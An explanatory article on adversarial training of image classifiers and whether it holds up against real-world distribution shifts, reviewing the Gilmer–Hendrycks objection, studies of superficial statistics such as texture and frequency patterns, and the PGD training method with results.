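# Does adversarial training hold up in real-world conditions when models rely on superficial statistics?

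## The objection to adversarial training and the terms it uses

In adversarial training, developers train a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail, and expect it to resist such alterations later. In 2019 Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks published an objection to this method in the online journal Distill. They wrote that image models trained this way are "biased towards different kinds of superficial statistics" rather than really robust, and that the training can therefore reduce a model's robustness in real-world settings. A superficial statistic is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in the training data without being what makes the answer correct, such as the green surroundings in many photographs of frogs.

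Gilmer and Hendrycks were commenting on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which traced the errors of image models under attack to patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Researchers who study changing data already accepted that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations, and Gilmer and Hendrycks regarded the paper's finding as a special case of this. On their view, a deliberate attack is the worst case of a change in the data, and a defence against one narrow kind of attack may do little to help a model handle other changes, or may make it handle them worse.

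### Classifiers, distribution shifts and adversarial examples

Most of the dispute concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Developers train a classifier by showing it many photographs with their correct labels and adjusting it to predict those labels. They then test it on photographs it hasn't seen. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered test photographs from the same source as the training photographs.

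A high score on such a test can be misleading. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) pointed out that people who assemble datasets tend to pick clean, typical views, while people with phones take unusual pictures. He photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged the picture only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, though they were not sure it was an apple. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

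An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker takes an image the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake. The apple also counts under his definition, because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model.

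To study small alterations, researchers need a number for "small", and a norm supplies one. Take a row of four grey pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let an attacker raise or lower each of them by 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.03. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the alteration (the square root of the summed squares), here 0.06, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.12. An alteration is norm-bounded if its norm stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for an alteration δ such that

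f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, an attack program searches within the limit ε for the alteration δ that maximises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that in nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small alterations, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it by at most ε.

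A norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting the four pixels one place to the right and repeating the first value to fill the gap gives 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70. The largest change is 0.30, ten times what the attacker needed, although a viewer would hardly notice a whole photograph moving by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues gave the one-pixel shift as an example of a subtle modification that is large in any of these norms for most images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, similarly describes a norm limit as a modelling assumption about the attacker, not a full theory of perceptual similarity.

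Goodfellow explained that researchers still use norms because they make scoring practical. Scoring a model on an altered image requires the image's correct label, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If the alteration is small enough, the original label still holds, so a computer can do the scoring. He called the result a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, and warned against mistaking it for a model of real security.

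The threat model is the set of alterations that a defender assumes the attacker can make. In its simplest form, as in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), it consists of a function that measures the size of an alteration and a limit on that size. Gilmer and colleagues wanted it to also describe the attacker's goal, how much the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker must start from a given input, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

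Adversarial training includes an attacker of this kind in the learning process. An automatic attack searches for the worst changes to the training images that the threat model allows, and the model learns to label the changed images correctly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have held up where many others failed, and note that it usually lowers clean accuracy.

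### The steps of the argument

Gilmer and Hendrycks did not number their premises, but their argument comes apart into four:

1. A classifier uses any statistic that predicts the label.
2. Some of these statistics stop predicting the label after deployment.
3. Adversarial training removes only the statistics that its threat model can disturb.
4. Other superficial statistics therefore remain, or gain weight in the model's decisions.

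If all four hold, adversarial training can make a model more resistant to the attack it trained on but cause it to perform worse in use.

Ilyas and colleagues themselves argued for the opening premise. Developers usually train classifiers only to maximise accuracy, and for that purpose a tail or a pair of ears is no more useful than any other equally predictive pattern. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, gives the example of a moderately accurate model that might associate a green background with the label "frog", and so label a green picture of a horse as a frog. The frog is a core feature, the part of the image that makes the label correct. The green background is a spurious feature, a superficial statistic separate from the core feature. The association helps the model classify test photographs from the same source, but it doesn't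 help with a photograph of a frog on a kitchen floor.

If developers adversarially train this model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attack can change every pixel by up to three per cent of the brightness scale. That may be enough to reverse a faint, fine-grained pattern, which would make it a non-robust feature that the training discourages the model from using. It is not enough to turn a lawn into a tiled floor. The green background still predicts "frog" in every altered training image, so the training gives the model no reason to stop using it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as robust only relative to a specified set of alterations, and in their framework adversarial training keeps a model from relying on features that those alterations can flip. The claim that the training removes only what its threat model can disturb therefore needs little experimental support, because it nearly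 restates what the training optimises.

The claim that other superficial statistics *gain* weight is stronger than the claim that they remain, and it needs a mechanism. An obvious candidate is substitution, in which a model that loses some of its predictive patterns has to get its accuracy from those that are left. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), a study of the convolutional networks common in image recognition, reports that adversarially trained models lean more towards simple features such as shape and colour than towards texture. This is evidence of a change in what models use, but shape is often a core feature. A model that moves from texture to an animal's outline has arguably improved, while one that moves to background colour has swapped one superficial statistic for another. Gilmer and Hendrycks based their own case on corrupted images, where adversarial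 training helped against fine-grained disturbances but hurt performance under fog and low contrast.

The conclusion is only that adversarial training *can* do harm, and how often it does depends on which statistics break in a given setting. Where real-world conditions mostly damage the fine patterns that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore, the model should do better than one that had only standard training on unaltered data. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), an earlier paper that Gilmer co-wrote, gives some reason to expect this for random noise. It presents evidence that errors under small attacks and errors on randomly corrupted images are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. If so, reducing one should reduce the other, at least for corruptions that resemble noise. Where conditions instead change colours, lighting or surroundings,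 the argument predicts that the adversarially trained model will do worse.

### Two meanings of "robust in real-world conditions"

"Real-world conditions" can mean attackers who ignore the norm limit, or natural shifts with no attacker. Gilmer and Hendrycks had both in mind when they called norm-bounded robustness mostly detached from security and from real-world robustness.

In a 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each is free to submit, and for each category looked for a real system that someone would want to attack.

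| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person can detect | They found no compelling case |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
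| Any input that carries a required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement; malware that still runs |
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The empty case in the top row is closest to the norm-bounded game. Researchers had often justified studying that game with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that people notice nothing but a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues answered that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes less effort, needs no knowledge of machine learning, and works from every angle and in any light.

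Some records from deployed systems also support this objection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal alteration. Because the sample covers only inputs marked as uncertain, it cannot show what attackers did when they went undetected. Still, these attackers did not need to keep their alterations within a norm limit. More recently, *Position* (2025) argues that research on certified robustness, which seeks mathematical guarantees against alterations within a stated limit, is poorly aligned with the security of models and may even harm it.

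Natural shifts happen without an adversary. Stop signs blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Cameras add noise and blur, which researchers call common corruptions. A model trained on one set of photographs is also used on others taken later, in different places and by different people.

An attacker can look for a single input that the model gets wrong and then, as Goodfellow noted, send it repeatedly, so even a very rare weakness matters. Without an attacker, success depends on how often the model makes errors on the inputs it actually receives. Adversarial training could remove rare weaknesses and still raise that error rate. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a stop-sign classifier would be worth having if it resisted imperceptible changes but did worse on unaltered signs.

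They also argued that a loss of clean accuracy is itself a security problem. In what they called the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. A defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs makes this easier. Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a different view in it. He held that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether the errors are easy to find and repeat, and that developers should weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack according to the mix of inputs they expect. In his lecture he gave an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where a defended model known as ALP became preferable to an undefended one only if attacks made up at least about 7.1% of the inputs. He cautioned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a cleverer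 attack could lower it. If the defended model's true accuracy under attack were lower, the break-even share of attacks would be higher.

### The reply from Ilyas and his co-authors

Distill published the objection together with a reply from Engstrom and colleagues, the team behind the original paper. They conceded the central point about scope, writing that norm-bounded alterations are "a very small subset" of those that models should withstand. They agreed that robustness research should widen, and expected a larger set of alterations to expose more non-robust features.

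They had instead been concerned with what they called human-alignment, the match between the patterns a model uses and the patterns people perceive. A small set of alterations was enough for that purpose, because it already showed that models rely on predictive patterns invisible to people. More families of such patterns, including those that Gilmer and Hendrycks described, would only strengthen the thesis.

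Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial examples are unsurprising, since models that fail under noise can be expected to have them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that failure under noise can be a sign of useful but non-robust features, but said that most researchers had not seen it that way. The common view was that sensitivity to noise is a defect in the model, such as a decision boundary too close to the data, and that better models would not have it. If the sensitivity comes from patterns that help prediction, there is no reason to expect a more accurate model to stop using them.

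Engstrom and colleagues did not address the objection that adversarial training makes a model rely on other superficial statistics and can make it perform worse in real-world use, and nothing they conceded or defended rules that objection out.

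## Evidence that image classifiers rely on superficial statistics

Gilmer and Hendrycks's first premise is that a classifier uses any statistic that predicts the label. Jo and Bengio (2017) tested a version of this premise in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, two years before the exchange in Distill. They wanted to explain why convolutional networks (CNNs) scored so well on new test photographs but could fail after changes that a person would barely notice. They hypothesized that training and test photographs share many superficial statistics, so a network could learn those and pass the test without learning what the objects look like.

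An ordinary test set could not show whether a network had learned to recognise objects or only surface patterns, so Jo and Bengio needed a second version of each dataset in which the surface patterns differed but people could still recognise every object. A network that had learned the objects should do about equally well on both versions. Other researchers had already shown that networks do badly on photographic negatives, but people also find negatives hard to recognise, so that result could not show which of the two the networks had learned.

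### Training on one kind of filtered image and testing on another

Jo and Bengio made their altered images with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the image, such as broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. A mask sets some waves to zero, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a picture.

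Jo and Bengio used two masks. The radial mask deletes every wave above a chosen frequency, which blurs the picture. The random mask deletes each wave with a probability of 10%, whatever its frequency. They drew the random mask once, so every image in the dataset lost the same waves.

Objects survive both masks because natural photographs have most of their energy at low and middle frequencies. The power P of a wave falls off with its frequency w roughly as

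P(w) ≈ A / |w|^(2 − η),

where A is a constant and η is a small number that depends on the kind of image. A wave of ten times the frequency therefore has about a hundredth of the power, and a picture without its finest waves has lost little that a person would miss. Some filtered pictures had visible artefacts or distorted colours. Jo and Bengio supported their claim that the objects stayed recognisable with sample pictures, not with a test on viewers.

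They ran the experiment on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, trucks and ships. They trained each network on one version of a dataset and tested it on all three. These are the error rates of their 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images | Largest gap |
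|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
| Low-frequency | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |

After ordinary training on unfiltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the network misclassified about 5% of unfiltered photographs but 23% of low-frequency ones. The largest gap, 28 percentage points, occurred when the network was trained on randomly filtered images and tested on low-frequency ones. On SVHN, the gap after ordinary training was about 6 points and the largest gap was about 8. Depth made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the gap after ordinary training was about 20 points with 92 layers and 18 with 200, and the largest gap was 28 points at both depths.

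The most direct evidence for the premise comes from the network trained only on low-frequency images. It misclassified 6.35% of the unfiltered photographs, so fine detail adds only about one percentage point of accuracy on this test. A network given ordinary training still relied on fine detail so heavily that its error rate more than quadrupled when that detail was removed.

However, part of each gap may be due to unfamiliar distortion. The network trained on low-frequency images did well on unfiltered photographs, so added detail did not confuse it. Yet it misclassified 17% of the randomly filtered images, which keep about nine-tenths of the waves it had learned from, probably because the distortion was new to it. The ordinary network also classified over three-quarters of the low-frequency images correctly, so it cannot have relied on fine detail alone.

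Training on all three versions at once cut the gap on CIFAR-10 to under 2 points. Jo and Bengio did not consider this a solution, because they thought it far more likely that the network was learning "a superficial robustness to the varying image statistics" than that it had learned the objects. They also thought some other alteration might open a new gap. They compared the result to adversarial training, in which adding one kind of adversarial example to the training data does not protect a network against adversarial examples in general. Gilmer and Hendrycks later made a similar objection. But Jo and Bengio did not try a further alteration on the network trained on all three versions, so the comparison remained an analogy.

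### Detail that people can hardly see

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) filtered images much more heavily, removing nearly everything a person could recognise. They trained classifiers on filtered ImageNet photographs and tested them on photographs filtered in the same way. One classifier reached over 50% accuracy from high-frequency detail so faint that the researchers had to rescale it to make it visible. Another reached over 30% from low-frequency images that looked like blobs of colour. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 categories, so guessing would give about 0.1%.

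These classifiers had nothing else to learn from, so the experiment shows that predictive patterns exist at both ends of the frequency spectrum, but not how much an ordinary classifier uses them. Yin and colleagues thought it unsurprising that ordinary classifiers would use them, and illustrated this with an artificial version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A model can learn the pixel's position and ignore the handwriting, and it will then do badly on images without the pixel. Yin and colleagues also measured how noise at each frequency affects a standard classifier, and found it sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This comes closer to showing that classifiers actually use these patterns.

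In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and gave each part separately to a network trained on whole images. They present eight images for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Wang and colleagues selected these eight images as illustrations, so the examples cannot show how common the effect is.

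Using such detail is different from overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of particular training images. The fine patterns can hold across training and test images alike, and people simply do not perceive them. Wang and colleagues derived a limit on robustness from this. Let x be an image with correct label y, and let x_l be its low-frequency part, which a person would also label y. Suppose that a network f relies on fine detail for this image, so that

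f(x) = y but f(x_l) ≠ y.

The alteration δ = x_l − x then turns a correct answer into a wrong one, although a person would give both images the same label. The network therefore cannot be robust on this image under any perturbation budget ε larger than ‖x_l − x‖, in any norm. To become robust there, it would have to stop relying on the detail, which could reduce its accuracy on other images where the detail helps.

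Two further results from Wang and colleagues suggest that a classifier does not use every predictive statistic equally. Networks learned low-frequency patterns early in training and added high-frequency ones later. When networks were trained on only the low-frequency part of each image and tested on unaltered photographs, their accuracy was 62% to 77%, depending on where the spectrum was split. Networks trained on only the high-frequency part reached at most 20%, and otherwise stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

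This is compatible with the 50% that Yin and colleagues obtained, because they tested their classifiers on filtered images. Training on fine detail alone does not expose a network to the broad areas of light and colour that dominate an unaltered photograph. Wang and colleagues conjectured that networks learn low frequencies first because people assemble and label the datasets, so the patterns people can see are most reliably linked to the labels.

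### Texture, shape and colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) made cue-conflict images, in which an object's shape and texture don't match. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. People tended to classify such images by shape. Geirhos and Michaelis concluded that ImageNet-trained networks are strongly biased towards texture.

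Their result is a concrete example of image classifiers relying on superficial statistics. Yin and colleagues cited it as a realistic case of a statistic that predicts well but is easily corrupted, since weather and digital artefacts can distort texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion. They argue that the texture in these images also carries colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only one place. A network that adds up evidence from all parts of an image will therefore have more evidence for the elephant than for the cat. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

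Burgert and colleagues also object that making two cues conflict tests which one a network prefers, not how much it depends on either. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue when two disagree but still classify ordinary photographs well without it. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the object's overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, the form of its parts. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the photographs to grey.

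Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a grid of written names. The table gives the accuracy that remained with each cue suppressed, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
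|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images paired with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter suppressed texture, and nearly three-quarters when the shuffling suppressed local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have appeared as a texture bias in the cue-conflict test.

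However, the suppressions were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in the images, while shuffling on a six-by-six grid left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy to the shuffling. Shuffled tiles also create straight edges that ordinary photographs do not have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and can leave artefacts. They also chose most of the photographs from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which may have favoured typical views.

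Comparing networks with people avoids much of this problem, because both saw the same altered images. On the finely shuffled photographs, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. With texture suppressed, people lost 2% and the network lost 20%. The network therefore depended more than people did on both local shape and texture.

The two experiments are compatible, because a ResNet-50 could classify a picture covered entirely in elephant skin as "elephant" and still recognise most cats after a filter has smoothed their fur.

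Burgert and colleagues then applied their method to fifteen datasets from three fields, using ResNet-50 each time. On everyday photographs, the networks depended most on local shape and lost little accuracy without texture or colour. Results varied across the medical datasets, but most of the networks trained on them lost a good deal of accuracy without colour. On aerial and satellite images, the networks depended on texture more than in the other two fields, and also on colour.

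These results are evidence against the idea that classifiers have a built-in preference for texture, but they support the first premise in its general form. The same architecture relied on different cues when the data changed. The training method also mattered, since a modern one more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that the cues networks use are superficial. Farmland and housing inherently differ in texture, and doctors examining skin or tissue samples often have to interpret colour. An ear or a wheel is a local shape, but it is also part of the labelled object. A network may rely on such cues more heavily than people do and still be using core features.

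### Natural patterns that act like planted triggers

Filters and shuffled tiles disturb broad kinds of cue, whereas Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, looked for specific patterns in ImageNet photographs. They compare these patterns to backdoors. In a typical backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a trigger, such as a small coloured square, always appears with one label. The trained model then tends to give that label whenever the trigger is present. Mandal and colleagues found that ordinary photographs can contain patterns with a similar effect, although nobody planted them.

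Researchers first identified patterns strongly linked to particular labels, using statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. They then showed that the remaining patterns directly change models' predictions in a predictable direction. These effects were more targeted than those of generic corruptions and carried over between model architectures.

The first premise predicts this transfer. If a pattern in the data predicts a label, models of different designs trained on those data can all learn to use it. Mandal and colleagues also took the result as a sign that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset rather than the peculiarities of one model. The result is stronger evidence that models use these patterns than high accuracy on filtered images, because the patterns influenced the predictions. However, a pattern can push a prediction towards a label without making that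 label the model's final answer, so its effect can be predictable but small.

Attackers could look for such patterns in a public dataset, without querying the target model, and then exploit them. Mandal and colleagues recommend that dataset auditors treat spurious patterns as possible points of attack as well as sources of bias.

### Removing superficial statistics directly

A developer who already knows which statistic is superficial can try to remove it. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), from the same university group as the study of high-frequency detail, treats fine texture as superficial. Its method, HEX, trains a classifier using only the part of the classifier's output that texture cannot explain.

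The method needs a description of texture that contains little information about the object. Wang and colleagues based their description on a table of how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. In a row of dark, light, dark and light pixels, dark comes immediately before light twice, and light comes immediately before dark once. Such counts can distinguish a striped surface from a smooth one, but they do not record where anything is.

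Wang and colleagues mixed images of digits from four datasets to test what a texture description of an image captures. Using the texture description, a simple classifier identified the source dataset 74% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, but identified the digit only 16% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Using the output of an ordinary network layer, it identified the digit 45% of the time.

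During training, the network computes two sets of category scores for each batch of images. One set, F_A, uses the image and the texture description together, and the other, F_G, uses the texture description alone. HEX combines them into

F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A,

where I is the identity matrix, and trains the network on F_L. This is a linear regression. It finds the best prediction of F_A from F_G, subtracts it, and keeps what is left over. Take two images and a single category, with full scores of 3 and 1 and texture scores of 1 and 1. The best prediction is twice the texture scores, or 2 and 2, which leaves 1 and −1. The amount that texture could account for has gone, and the difference between the images remains. After training, the classifier works with the texture input set to zero.

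Wang and colleagues tested HEX on handwritten digits using Jo and Bengio's filters. In one version, the training images of digits 0 to 4 had one filter pattern and those of digits 5 to 9 had another, so the pattern partly predicted the digit. The test images had a third pattern. HEX clearly outperformed other methods in the most difficult of these tests. In another experiment, they placed animated faces in front of backgrounds that correlated with the facial expression in training but not in the test. As the correlation grew stronger, most methods became less accurate, while HEX's accuracy stayed relatively stable.

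Gains were smaller on a more realistic benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where a classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. HEX raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, from 67.0% to 70.2%. It helped most on cartoons, where accuracy rose from 63.1% to 69.7%, and hardly at all on photographs. The texture description also retains some information about the object. HEX removes that information too, which slightly lowers accuracy on standard handwritten digits.

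Geirhos and Michaelis trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a restyled copy of ImageNet in which a photograph's texture no longer helps predict its label. The architecture had relied on texture when trained on ImageNet, but it learned to rely on shape when trained on the restyled images. They found that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness.

Burgert and colleagues cite later findings that restyling images may improve robustness independently of any shift towards shape, and that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. They also cite a warning that a push towards shape may be counterproductive in medical imaging. Jo and Bengio's doubt about training on several filters also applies here, since a network could learn to tolerate varied textures without learning much more about the objects.

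### When a predictive pattern counts as superficial

In another experiment, HEX, which removes texture information, lowered accuracy on two of three test sets. Wang and colleagues used pictures of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The webcam and SLR pictures have similar backgrounds, and the Amazon pictures have different ones. HEX raised accuracy on the Amazon pictures from 11.2% to 14.7%. It lowered accuracy on the SLR pictures from 40.5% to 34.3% when the training data included webcam pictures, and on the webcam pictures from 40.0% to 37.8%.

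Wang and colleagues counted all three results in favour of HEX. A classifier that ignores backgrounds should do better when the backgrounds change, and worse when they stay the same and help identify the object. But a developer whose classifier will only work in that office would have no reason to use HEX.

A pattern can be irrelevant to what a label means and still be reliable. To judge its relevance, one can change only that pattern and check whether the correct label changes. A stapler is still a stapler on a different desk, so the desk is a superficial statistic. If asphalt replaces the crops in an aerial photograph of a field, the label "field" is no longer correct, so the texture of the crops is a core feature. A pattern's reliability depends on where people use the model, so inspecting the training photographs cannot establish it.

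Researchers define superficial features differently, and a cat's fur counts as superficial under some definitions but not others. Fur is a core feature in the sense that it is part of the cat. Jo and Bengio treated a pattern as superficial if a filter could change it while people still recognised the object. Fur texture meets that test, because people can still recognise a slightly blurred cat. Wang and colleagues classed fine texture as superficial from the start. Fur may disappear in fog or in a poor photograph, but in sharp pictures it may predict "cat" as well as the outline does.

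Gilmer and Hendrycks's objection is strongest for patterns that are both irrelevant to the label and unreliable in use. A model that relies on an irrelevant pattern loses no accuracy while the pattern holds. Relevant patterns can also be unreliable: a model that identifies cats by their fur has learned something true about cats but can still fail in fog. Adversarial training separates patterns by how large a change it takes to reverse them, not by whether they are relevant or reliable.

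## How adversarial training works and which features it removes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which most later researchers have studied it. In standard training, a program adjusts a network's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the average loss L on the training images is small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each image first, and looked for weights that solve

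min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images x and their labels y. S is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, such as every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training, which lowers the loss that the attack achieves. Statisticians have studied such problems since Abraham Wald's papers of the 1930s and 1940s. A neural network's loss has so many local maxima and minima that a program can only approximate the maximisation and the minimisation.

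### One training step

For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It moves each image to a random starting point within the allowed set.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss.
3. It changes every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It moves any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
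5. It repeats the gradient, the change and the projection a set number of times.
6. It updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

The attack part is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. One round of it is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, whose pixels have brightness values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven rounds with α = 2. A pixel of brightness 100 must then stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, the first round moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

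An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against it with a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of alterations it produces but remained vulnerable to PGD.

### The case for the method

Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks, so attackers could respond by changing the attack. The min-max objective covers every alteration in S, so if the loss is small even for the worst of them, no attack within the limit can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

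This guarantee depends on the program finding alterations close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that it does, but they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different alterations with very similar losses, none much higher than the rest. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. A classical theorem guarantees that updating the weights on the worst alterations lowers the worst-case loss, but only if the loss is smooth and the worst alterations are found exactly. Neither condition holds here, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

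Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-round PGD attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images with standard training. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, while a single-step attack reduced a standard network to 6.4%. These are early results, from 2017. The method also needed large networks, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same category.

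Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training has benefits beyond resistance to attack. They mapped which pixels most affect a network's loss. The maps looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other features a person would notice for adversarially trained ones. They then attacked both kinds of network with much larger perturbations than those used in adversarial training. The images that fooled standard networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those that fooled adversarially trained networks often looked like members of another category. Adversarial training also raised accuracy on unaltered images when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits, but this advantage shrank and then reversed with more data.

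Tsipras and colleagues explained the resemblance to human vision by noting that people already ignore small changes to pixels. A network that has to ignore them too can no longer rely on patterns people cannot see. If so, adversarial training should move models towards core features, contrary to what Gilmer and Hendrycks expected. But a network can still rely on features that people see clearly and that have nothing to do with the label, such as the edges in a lawn in the background.

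### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues describe precisely what adversarial training removes. They consider two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- It is *robust* if it stays correlated under the worst allowed alteration: E[ min_{δ ∈ S} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
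- It is *non-robust* if it is useful but an attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Under adversarial training's min-max objective, relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss because the attack can change that feature to indicate the wrong label.

To test whether real photographs contain both kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the first set, they paired each training image with an unrelated image and adjusted the unrelated image's pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both almost identically. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Because they had chosen the unrelated image without regard to the label, only the features that the adversarially trained network used still predicted the label. They built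 a control set in the same way from a standard network.

They then gave new networks standard training on these sets and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without an attack and under attacks with two ℓ2 budgets:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
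| Standard, images built from the adversarially trained network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
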